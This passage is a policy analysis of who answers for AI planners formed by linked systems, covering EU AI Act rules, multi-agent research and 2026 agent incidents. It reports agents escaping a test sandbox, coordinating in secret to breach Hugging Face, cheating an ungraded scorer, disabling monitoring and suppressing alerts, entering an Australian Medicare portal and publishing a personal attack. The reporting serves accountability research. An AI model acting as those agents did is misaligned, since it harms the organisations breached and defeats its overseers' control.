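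Fines have the same weakness as liability when a party has little money. If the factory with €10 million could lose no more than that in total, the regulator would have to catch about 23% of careless factories to make precautions worthwhile. The regulator could instead order the API provider to suspend the factory's access until the factory complied. This would work however little money the factory had, but not if the factory used a downloaded model.

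Separate duties can also leave gaps, since no legislator will foresee every task. The simplest remedy is to make one party responsible for anything the law has not assigned to someone else. For planners, this should be the assembler, because it chooses the parts and can decide not to connect them. This remedy requires an identifiable assembler, and finding one is much harder when separate organisations' systems begin to plan together without anyone deciding that they should.

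## When systems run by different parties plan only together

In Case 3, three systems run by different parties form a planner only when connected. A map company's system publishes delivery routes, a forecaster's system estimates the cost of each route, and a freight company's system books the cheapest one.

### One delivery, three systems

Suppose the freight company has to move a container from a port to a factory in three legs.

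| System | What it does on the first leg | What its operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Map company's | Lists 12 routes | Somebody downloaded the list |
| Forecaster's | Returns 12 cost estimates | 12 routes from a customer's software |
| Freight company's | Books the cheapest route, at €410 | The routes, the estimates and the booking |

When the container arrives at the first transfer point, the freight system posts its new position, the map system lists 12 onward routes, and the process repeats. After three legs, the group has compared 36 options.

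So far the group chooses each leg only by its own estimated cost, so it may book a cheap first leg that leads to an expensive second one. That changes if the forecaster adds the expected cost of the rest of the journey to each estimate. The first booking then depends partly on the expected cost of the third leg, even though the forecaster proposes nothing and the freight system only picks the lowest number.

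Suppose the cheapest route runs past a school. The estimates cover fuel, tolls and delays but not danger to pedestrians, so 300 lorries a day start using that road. A regulator who inspected the systems separately would find an accurate map, an accurate forecast and a sensible purchase.

The freight company looks most like an assembler, since its system chooses the quote. But if choosing the lowest quote alone made someone the builder of a planner, the rule would cover everyone who uses a price-comparison site.

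### Designed and undesigned chains

A chain is designed if somebody decided to connect the systems. If the freight company's engineers wrote code that calls the other two systems, the company is the assembler, and the case resembles Case 1 with more suppliers.

A chain is harder to classify when the freight company gives an AI agent only a goal, such as cheap delivery, and the agent finds the other systems. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different companies find and call one another, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to outside tools. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Maartje Nugteren writes that such protocols now allow providers' systems to coordinate on a large scale. Nugteren is a policy fellow at Mila, a Quebec AI research institute, and also works on responsible AI at Microsoft.

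The freight company in this version chose to let its agent pick partners, so a restriction should treat the company as the organiser even though it didn't choose the forecaster itself. Otherwise, any company could avoid the duty by having an agent make the connections.

In a fully undesigned chain, nobody looks for partners. Suppose the map system automatically lists more variants of the routes customers request most. Freight systems keep requesting the cheap ones, so the map system ends up extending the cheapest routes, much as the scaffold in Case 1 extends its three best candidates. The map system's programmers only meant to offer popular routes, and no one wrote a search loop.

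It is uncertain how likely this is. Nugteren cites the Flash Crash of 2010 as a precedent. One sell order set off reactions among many trading programs and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, although no individual program malfunctioned. The crash shows that separately run systems can cause harm together, but those programs were not jointly searching for the best plan. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, supposedly isolated agents did coordinate, but a single company ran them. There appears to be no documented case of separate organisations' systems accidentally forming a capable planner.

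### Can a group do more than its members?

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that researchers should take seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will first appear in a group of more limited agents with complementary skills, which the paper calls "patchwork AGI". Most safety work assumes that AGI will arrive as one very capable system. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the limited agents should trade with one another in controlled markets, with audit trails, reputations and human oversight.

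If separate systems can plan together in ways that none of them can alone, a capability threshold that regulators apply to each system separately could miss the most capable planner. Three systems might each use 40% of the training compute that triggers a restriction. Their total would be 120%, but three weak systems aren't necessarily as capable as one strong one. Experiments are needed to find out whether they are, and the results so far are mixed.

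*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with several kinds of group across 180 configurations, allowing each the same amount of text. On a financial analysis benchmark, groups with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

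The researchers designed those groups, but in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), Pappu, El and colleagues let teams of language models organise themselves. The teams consistently failed to match their best member, even when told which member that was. They tended to compromise between expert and non-expert opinions instead of following the expert.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Christoph Riedl tested whether agents could coordinate without exchanging messages. Each agent guessed a number, and the group learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl measured whether the agents' combined behaviour predicted the group's next moves better than each agent's behaviour did alone. With basic instructions, the agents influenced one another over time but hardly coordinated. When Riedl gave each agent a personality and told it to consider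 what the others might do, they began to complement one another.

These results suggest that good coordination still depends heavily on someone designing it, which makes a powerful undesigned planner less likely for now. They are weaker evidence about Case 3, because the agents in the experiments mostly had similar abilities, whereas the map company, the forecaster and the freight company each control something the others lack. Stronger models may also coordinate better than the ones tested. Other research has found that people can misuse combinations of models that are each safe alone.

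### The combined-configuration rule

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems, published on 19 May 2026, come closest to a legal rule for Case 3. Paragraph 75 covers several AI systems that form part of a more complex one. If their combined intended purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, the Commission would classify the whole configuration as a single AI system. The stated aim is to stop companies from avoiding the high-risk rules by splitting a product into parts.

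Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets providers exempt some systems in the listed fields, for instance those that perform only narrow procedural tasks. Under the draft, providers cannot use that exemption for a part if the overall configuration influences key aspects of a high-risk decision. Under paragraph 76, this rule does not cover parts that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the decision.

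The draft applies the same principle to agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions, if the actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Choosing a delivery route is not on the high-risk list, so the rule would not cover the container example. It would cover a similar chain for recruitment, in which one system lists possible candidates, a second scores them and a third invites the best to interview. A program that only reserved the interview room would probably be separable.

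Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, says that the guidance effectively rules out artificial segmentation and that classification must reflect the system "as deployed". This is fair for a company that divides its own product into modules, but too optimistic for separate organisations, because the draft still ties agentic chains to an intended purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox includes that condition in its summary.

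The rule is not final. The consultation was due to end on 23 June, but *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act help site, gives a later deadline of 23 July, with formal adoption to follow. No adopted version appears to exist as of early October 2026.

### Who provides a system that nobody supplied?

The draft rule determines when several systems count as one, but not who the provider of that system is. If a recruitment agency connected the three systems for its own use, the agency is clearly the provider. Data Protection Report lists creating an agent for a high-risk purpose as one way an organisation becomes a provider.

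If the three organisations agreed to connect their systems, none of them has clearly developed the combined system. They could name one organisation as the provider in a contract or set up a joint company to be the provider. The draft does not require either, and it gives regulators no way to choose a provider if the organisations do neither.

The rule becomes circular when nobody designed the chain. Under paragraph 77, a system's intended use is the purpose its provider has defined, and paragraph 78 requires the provider to assess that use before placing the system on the market or putting it into service. A chain that nobody designed or released has no provider to define its purpose. Without a defined purpose, the three systems do not clearly form a single high-risk system that could have a provider.

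The phrase "joint outputs" in paragraph 75 may offer a solution, since it concerns effects rather than intentions. A regulator could argue that three systems form a single system whenever their outputs together decide who gets an interview. That argument would be hard to defend for agents, because the sentence about them expressly requires an intended purpose.

In recruitment, the gap may matter little. A system intended to choose people for interview is normally high-risk by itself, so the third system's provider would have duties anyway. But a planning restriction would not cover a system that picks the lowest of 12 numbers, because that system is not a planner by itself.

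A legislator could still borrow the rule with two changes. The first would replace the high-risk purpose with a test of function, so that linked systems counted as one if together they generated, scored and selected courses of action. The second would name a default provider, and the best candidate is the operator of the system that acts on the result, because it can stop the plan by declining to act. The default should apply only above the restriction's capability threshold, to spare ordinary buyers.

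### Duties that end at the company's boundary

Nugteren welcomes the draft rule but identifies the same limit. The rule covers only the high-risk purposes the Act already lists, so it misses collective risks from separately controlled agents when no single configuration serves one of those purposes.

Other duties in the Act have a similar weakness. Providers of high-risk systems must analyse how their systems interact with others, but each provider sees only its own side of the interaction and has no mechanism for sharing what it finds. The Code of Practice lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that developers must evaluate in a model. Nugteren objects that testing one model cannot reveal behaviour that exists only when several interact.

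No company could test every combination either, since 100 route publishers, 100 forecasters and 100 freight systems make a million possible chains. Nugteren suggests testing types of situation instead, such as competitive pressure or conflicting instructions. Developers would document what they know about interactions and state what they have not tested, while system providers and deployers would test in the settings they can see.

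Information about serious incidents would also be split between regulators. Providers of systemic-risk models report to the AI Office, and providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. In the delivery example, none of the three systems is high-risk, so their providers might not have to report an accident outside the school at all.

Nugteren recommends that the Commission consider adding agents above some autonomy threshold to the high-risk list. Regulators would look at whether an agent can start tasks unprompted and how sensitive its tools are. This could help with an agent that seeks out its own partners, but it would probably miss the delivery chain that nobody designed. The map system only publishes lists and the forecaster only answers requests, so neither would seem very autonomous.

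### Cause and foresight

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a way to assign responsibility for harm from a combination that no single party designed. They start with each party's causal contribution:

contribution = P(harm with the party's decisions) − P(harm without them)

A party is responsible in proportion to its contribution, but only if a reasonably informed party in its position would have foreseen the harm. A company therefore cannot escape responsibility by keeping poor documentation. Any remaining responsibility falls on institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that could have closed the gap in responsibility but did not.

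Suppose the risk of a serious accident outside the school is 10% a year with the chain and 4% if any one of the three companies withdraws. Each company's contribution is 6 percentage points. Because every company is necessary, the contributions add up to 18 points, although the chain raises the risk by only 6. The companies would have equal weight if all three could have foreseen the danger. If none could, their shares would be zero and the institutions would bear all the responsibility.

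The formula is less helpful if only the freight company could have foreseen the danger. The other two then have no share, but the definitions don't determine how the freight company and the institutions divide the total, so a court would still have to decide. The method also needs a reliable estimate of what would have happened without each company, which is hard to get if another forecaster would have replaced the original one.

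Hu and colleagues also trained programs to predict from the early part of an agent's activity log whether the task would fail. On four benchmarks, the programs did much better than chance. In a web-browsing example, one of them flagged a badly aimed search about a quarter of the way through. Hu and colleagues hold the developer of the agent's search skill responsible for that search, and the platform operator responsible for a later redirect to an outside search engine. They made those attributions themselves, since the program predicts only whether a task will fail.

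Finding the fault is difficult even with complete logs, which nobody has in Case 3. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which state-of-the-art AI identified the agent that caused a failure only 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and marked 15% to 30% of cases as uncertain.

### Four candidates for the duty

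**The organiser of the chain.** If a chain has an organiser, that organiser should have the main duty, for the same reasons as an assembler in Case 1. Any company that sends out an agent with permission to find its own partners counts as an organiser, and companies that agree to connect their systems would share the role. The weakness of this approach is that a chain nobody designed has no organiser.

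The duty could also cover every knowing participant, including the map company and the forecaster, but the law would have to define knowledge narrowly, because every forecaster knows that customers use forecasts to make choices. The duty should begin only when a company has specific reason to think its system is part of a planner strong enough to fall under the restriction. That reason might be a warning from another participant, or a log of one customer repeatedly submitting extensions of the best-scoring routes.

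A participant with such knowledge should have to tell the others and stop supplying the chain until someone has made it safe. Joint liability could apply to any later harm. Companies might avoid looking for problems to escape this duty, so it should also cover what a reasonable check of their own records would have shown.

A platform or protocol operator's options depend on the service it runs. The maintainers of an open protocol publish a specification and usually see no traffic, so the most they can do is build identifiers into the standard. The operator of a registry, where agents look one another up, can see which agents searched for which services. The operator of a relay that carries the messages can see the whole loop. Osogami's proposal to count a group's actions together needs a central controller, and a relay could act as one.

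The AI Act has no separate role for any of these services. A legislator could require registries and relays to keep records, verify identities and remove an agent when a regulator orders it. Making them answer for every planner whose parts connect through them would go too far, because two agents that meet through a registry can communicate directly afterwards. Strict liability would also encourage relays to read everyone's messages.

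**No one answers until a regulator gives notice.** The three companies could operate until a regulator told them that their systems were planning together. After that, any company that continued unchanged would be in breach. This rule is the fairest for a chain that formed by accident. It would also let the regulator choose the cheapest remedy, since one change may be enough. The regulator might order the forecaster to include danger to pedestrians in its estimates, or the freight company to avoid the school.

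Notice takes time, however, and a chain that made one booking a minute would make 14,400 in ten days. That may be tolerable for deliveries, but Cohen is concerned about a planner that could prevent people from switching it off, and a letter might arrive too late. For the strongest systems, a relay should be able to suspend a suspicious chain before the regulator finishes its inquiry.

A regulator also has to find out about the chain. Nugteren recommends letting users, researchers and civil society groups report suspected incidents, because some patterns are easier to see from outside. Parents at the school would probably notice the lorries before any of the three companies did.

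### Agent identifiers and shared records

Each of these duties depends on different evidence.

| Who has the duty | Records needed | Identifiers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Contracts, the code that connects the systems, and instructions to any agent that may choose partners | The name of each system's operator |
| Knowing participant | Requests sent and received, warnings, and the company's response | A verified identifier for every system it deals with, and a number for the chain |
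| Registry or relay | Which agent looked up or called which, and when | An identifier for each running copy of an agent, linked to its operator |
| No one until notice | Enough stored records to reconstruct the chain, and proof of when notice arrived | Identifiers that a regulator can trace to a legal person |

The freight system would create the chain number with its first request, and every system that received the number would attach it to its own subsequent requests. Without one, the map company's log shows a download and the forecaster's log shows 12 enquiries, with nothing to connect them. An identifier for each running copy matters because the freight company might run 500 copies of the same agent, only one of which used the school road.

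Nugteren recommends verifiable identifiers and structured logs of agents' interactions. The logs would be more detailed and kept longer where the risk is higher. Pilots would come before binding standards because the technology is at an early stage. Nugteren also proposes that the companies involved investigate jointly, coordinated by the AI Office. Each company could keep its own log and disclose it only for an investigation, so that the freight company's competitors would not learn its routes and prices.

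Record-keeping costs money, which favours large companies. Hu and colleagues reply that a lack of trust holds agents back more than the cost of records does. Their evidence is business surveys and an analogy with self-driving cars, which does not prove that a small forecaster could afford the system. Limiting the record-keeping duty to chains that include a highly capable model would spare most small firms.

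Identifiers would help least with chains that nobody designed. If the map company posts its routes on a public web page, the freight system can read them without identifying itself, and no chain number passes between them. The map company could require every automated reader to log in, but then it would have to give up open publication to guard against a planner that may never form.

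## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about knowledge and control

The positions on who should answer for a planner depend partly on who could foresee what the combined parts would do, who could see them doing it, and who could stop them. Incidents in 2026 offer some evidence on these questions. Most involved AI agents that entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. None breached a planning restriction, because no such restriction appears to be in force.

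### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had itself developed the models, hosted them on its own systems and assembled most of the software around them.

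OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days of work at the company for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents pursued several approaches at once and reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

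If a regulator treated these agents as one system, that system might well count as a planner. Nobody designed the group, so the incident weakens the earlier experimental evidence that good coordination needs a designer. But OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents, and all the agents ran in one company's test environment. The incident is therefore much better evidence about one developer's agents than about the three unrelated organisations in Case 3.

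OpenAI had several warnings. According to its technical report of August 2026, an internal team noticed improvised messaging and forbidden internet access around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a running evaluation, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service. They took it offline and made repairs, and cyber evaluations resumed two days later. The leaders of incident response did not yet realise how significant the agents' communication was.

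OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Seeing that the agents were communicating and getting out did not require predicting the attack on Hugging Face.

Different employees knew different parts of what had happened. A standard based on what a careful developer would have found should therefore count everything the developer's staff had seen, even if they had not shared it with one another.

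### What the test itself contributed

The test problems came from the benchmark ExploitGym, which had warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

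The scoring may have made matters worse. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), which relays reporting by *Fortune*, describes an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. An agent that could not solve a task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or the scorer caught it cheating. Suppose that success scores 1 and failure scores 0, and that cheating succeeds with probability *p*. Cheating then has an expected score of *p*, which is always better than an honest zero. If getting caught cost one point, the expected score would be

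p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

and cheating would pay only if it worked more than half the time. Knox thinks the missing penalty was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

The software around the model mattered too. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the software and instructions from its public products instead of a lightweight research set-up. This is good evidence for holding the assembler answerable, since the assembler chooses that software. But OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, and Wijk and colleagues were not asked to check the claims in its report.

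The developer still matters, however. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that the model had increasingly probed systems it was not meant to touch, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. An outside assembler could not have seen those training records. OpenAI made many of these measurements only after the attack, so they show what a developer can find out rather than what OpenAI knew beforehand.

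### Who saw the attack and who could stop it

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its timeline, which Dubach summarises, the agents entered its production systems on 11 July and the company cut off their access on 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company could tell an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent used. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July.

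The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a seemingly unrelated alert led OpenAI's investigators to the company's own agents. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July, and several details matched. Nine days had passed since the attack on Hugging Face's production systems began, but the comparison settled most of the question within a day. This supports a shared duty to exchange information and is a practical argument for agent identifiers.

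Hugging Face could protect itself, but only OpenAI could switch off the agents. OpenAI stopped the active evaluations after the alert of 19 July and ended all use of the research model by 25 July.

The delay casts doubt on the expectation that API providers will catch planners. OpenAI had the models, the servers, the surrounding code and the agents' written reasoning, which is far more than an API provider sees of a customer's product, and it still took nine days. It also had an automatic review tool that it was not using there. When OpenAI later ran the tool on some of the agents' records, it found that the tool would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The case therefore supports a duty to look, but it gives little reason to think that a provider who looks will always find something in time.

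Monitoring can also fail when it is switched on. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### "Rogue agents" and the California lawsuit

Many accounts of the incident describe the agents as rogue or misaligned. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that this language distracts from how the company designed the test and what its managers decided. They warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour may end up helping the company defend itself. The objection is sound for the Hugging Face incident, where people chose the tasks, removed the usual safeguards and let testing resume on 7 July.

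California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law and became a public nuisance. A spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

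That reply may help OpenAI on fairness, but it also makes it harder to argue that the problem was unforeseeable, because if every major lab has identified it, a careful lab should be preparing for it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that no court has ruled on the claims. The suit still indicates where a regulator looks first, in this case at the organisation that ran the test.

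### Evaluations that reached other companies

Tests by developers other than OpenAI also affected outsiders. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Models from Meta and Google also reached outside companies during evaluations. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by its partner Irregular, an AI security company.

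Meta's explanation separates the roles that OpenAI combined. If it is right, one company supplied the model and another made the mistake in the test set-up, which is close to the division between developer and assembler in Case 1. That would be a reason to hold the assembler responsible, because a developer that hands over a model cannot correct a setting on somebody else's system.

But Meta, unlike a developer whose model a stranger has downloaded, knew who its partner was and what the test was for. Before supplying the model, it could have asked for evidence that the environment was closed. Whether the component-parts doctrine would protect Meta depends on how much it helped design the test, and a statement from one of the two parties is not enough to establish that.

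### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending gained access to a non-public statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says the agent did not reach any patient records. The harm seems to have been small, though the delay was long. The dates in this table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in November.

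| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has noted the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the Australian authorities | 83 |
| 11 September | Officials see the email | 84 |

The failure to notice the breach lasted 54 days, and the failure to report it lasted another 29. A law could more easily prevent the second failure. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and tried to reach their technical counterparts, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza* (2026), a Polish account of BBC reporting. The message went to a general mailbox. Kwon apologised and accepted that this was not enough.

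OpenAI has since added real-time monitoring and now notifies affected parties before it fully understands what happened. Kwon said these changes let OpenAI tell the government of New South Wales within 48 hours about another intrusion. If so, OpenAI could have avoided much of the earlier delay.

This case supports assigning part of a shared duty to the developer, because only OpenAI could connect the access to its agent. It also shows why a rule should not rely on victims to detect intrusions. Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days, but the Australian authorities learned of theirs from an email.

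### A private agent with several model providers

The closest of these incidents to Case 2 is one that Yiheng Yao describes. In February 2026, a coding agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a software maintainer. A private individual ran the agent with OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model use tools and online accounts. Shambaugh wrote on his blog that the operator later came forward anonymously. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

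The operator in this case could have switched the agent off or reviewed its posts before publication, and that control is clearly a reason to hold the operator responsible as the assembler. The operator may not have foreseen this particular attack, but could easily have foreseen that an unsupervised agent with a blog might publish something harmful.

It also exposes the practical weakness of that position, since a regulator cannot easily fine an anonymous person. A duty on API providers would not have helped much either, because each provider saw only part of the agent's work, and a request to draft a critical blog post looks ordinary. The free software's developers were better placed to reduce the risk by setting cautious defaults.

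### Knowledge and control in each case

| | Hugging Face | Tests of other developers' models | Medicare portal | Private coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who built the model** | OpenAI | Anthropic, Meta and Google | OpenAI | Several developers |
| **Who built the surrounding software** | OpenAI, with some parts from others | Irregular had a role in Meta's case, according to Meta | Apparently OpenAI | OpenClaw's authors; the operator set it up |
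| **Who noticed** | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic disclosed its own cases | OpenAI | The maintainer |
| **How long that took** | About two days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI | Up to four months until Anthropic's disclosure | Up to 54 days, then 29 more to tell Australia | Soon after the agent published its post |
| **Who could stop it** | Hugging Face could block access; only OpenAI could stop the agents | Whoever ran the test | OpenAI | The operator |
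| **Who accepted responsibility** | OpenAI admitted its models' role but disputes California's claims | Meta blamed its partner | OpenAI apologised | The operator came forward anonymously |

In each of these cases, whoever was running the agent could have stopped it. This is the best support here for giving the assembler the main duty. The knowledge needed to foresee what the agents would do was more divided between developers and operators. OpenAI had training records that no customer could have read, while the operator of the coding agent knew about the instructions and the blog, which no developer had seen.

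### What the AI Act requires companies to report

The AI Act has two duties to report serious incidents. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the national authorities about an incident that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
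- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The normal limit is 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Deployers who identify a serious incident must inform the provider.

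The other duty, in Article 55, requires developers of systemic-risk models to report to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

Measured from when it became aware, OpenAI disclosed its connection to the Hugging Face attack quickly. It found the connection on 20 July and announced it on 21 July, although the attack had ended eight days before the announcement. A deadline that starts with awareness does not shorten the time a company takes to discover an incident, and it gives more time to a company that looks less carefully. In the Medicare case, if the Code had applied to an Australian portal and the breach had counted as serious, the 29 days between noting the breach and sending the email would have been far too long.

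The duty might also not have covered the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack, a research model that OpenAI never released, because the Act's exclusion for models used only in research may apply to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, had a smaller role. A planning restriction that borrowed these rules should also require developers to report incidents involving unreleased models.

Australia may go further. Its government has accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* (2026). Companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately, and a new regulator could evaluate models and impose penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation next year. A separate parliamentary inquiry has recommended placing independent experts inside leading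 AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

### Why the causal link is hard to establish

In the Hugging Face case, the possible causes included the research model's training, the impossible tasks, the scoring, the missing safeguards, and flaws in another supplier's software. The agents also used a service that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had made publicly accessible. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief as saying the company's platform was not compromised. That may well be true, but the customer's service on the platform was still part of the chain of events.

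Removing any one of these parts might have prevented the attack, or the agents might have found another way. An investigator would have to rerun the test without that part to find out, but agents can behave differently from one run to the next.

The two reports on the incident differ about the motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked. This could affect who answers for the attack, because the first explanation points to tasks the agents could not solve and the second to OpenAI's grading.

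Wijk and colleagues had unusually good evidence, including about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They had so much evidence that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information. The researchers say their report notes anything else OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. If the model, the scaffold and the tools had belonged to three companies, each would have held only some of these records.

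A reasonable likelihood is therefore the right standard for reporting. If a company had to prove the cause first, it would have an excuse to wait, and the other companies in the chain would learn of the danger only after the investigation.

### What developers disclose about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, shows how little outsiders could learn about AI agents before these incidents. It documents 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. Developers had published no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents, and no information was available about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

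Developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but a company that builds on one of these agents cannot rely on results it has never seen, and a regulator cannot compare what the developer foresaw with what later happened. Most of the agents also depended on a few families of models, so a weakness in one model could affect many products whose makers did not know about it.

The Index weakens the argument that assemblers have all the knowledge they need. It better supports a shared duty to disclose, with developers reporting how their models behave inside agents and assemblers reporting how they tested the finished product.

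### Which incidents become public

Most known cases come from developers' own testing, where the developer and the assembler are often the same organisation. Such cases can show that the organisation had knowledge and control, but not which of its two roles should carry the duty. The private coding agent and the evaluation that Meta blamed on Irregular are more useful here, but there are too few such cases to support a general rule.

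When developers test a model, they often remove safeguards to measure its full ability, and they keep detailed records. A business that runs an agent for its own purposes may keep more safeguards but fewer records, so an incident there could be less likely both to happen and to be discovered.

Companies then decide what to publish. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), California's complaint says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. If both figures are right, the public could see at most about a third of the cases. The total comes from OpenAI itself and does not represent 80 confirmed attacks.

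The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had examined hundreds of millions of interaction records for similar intrusions into Australian government services and found none. That is reassuring, but it covers only one company and one country, and nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the search. Logs from ordinary customers' agents would be more informative for a planning restriction, because the developer and the assembler of those agents are usually different organisations.
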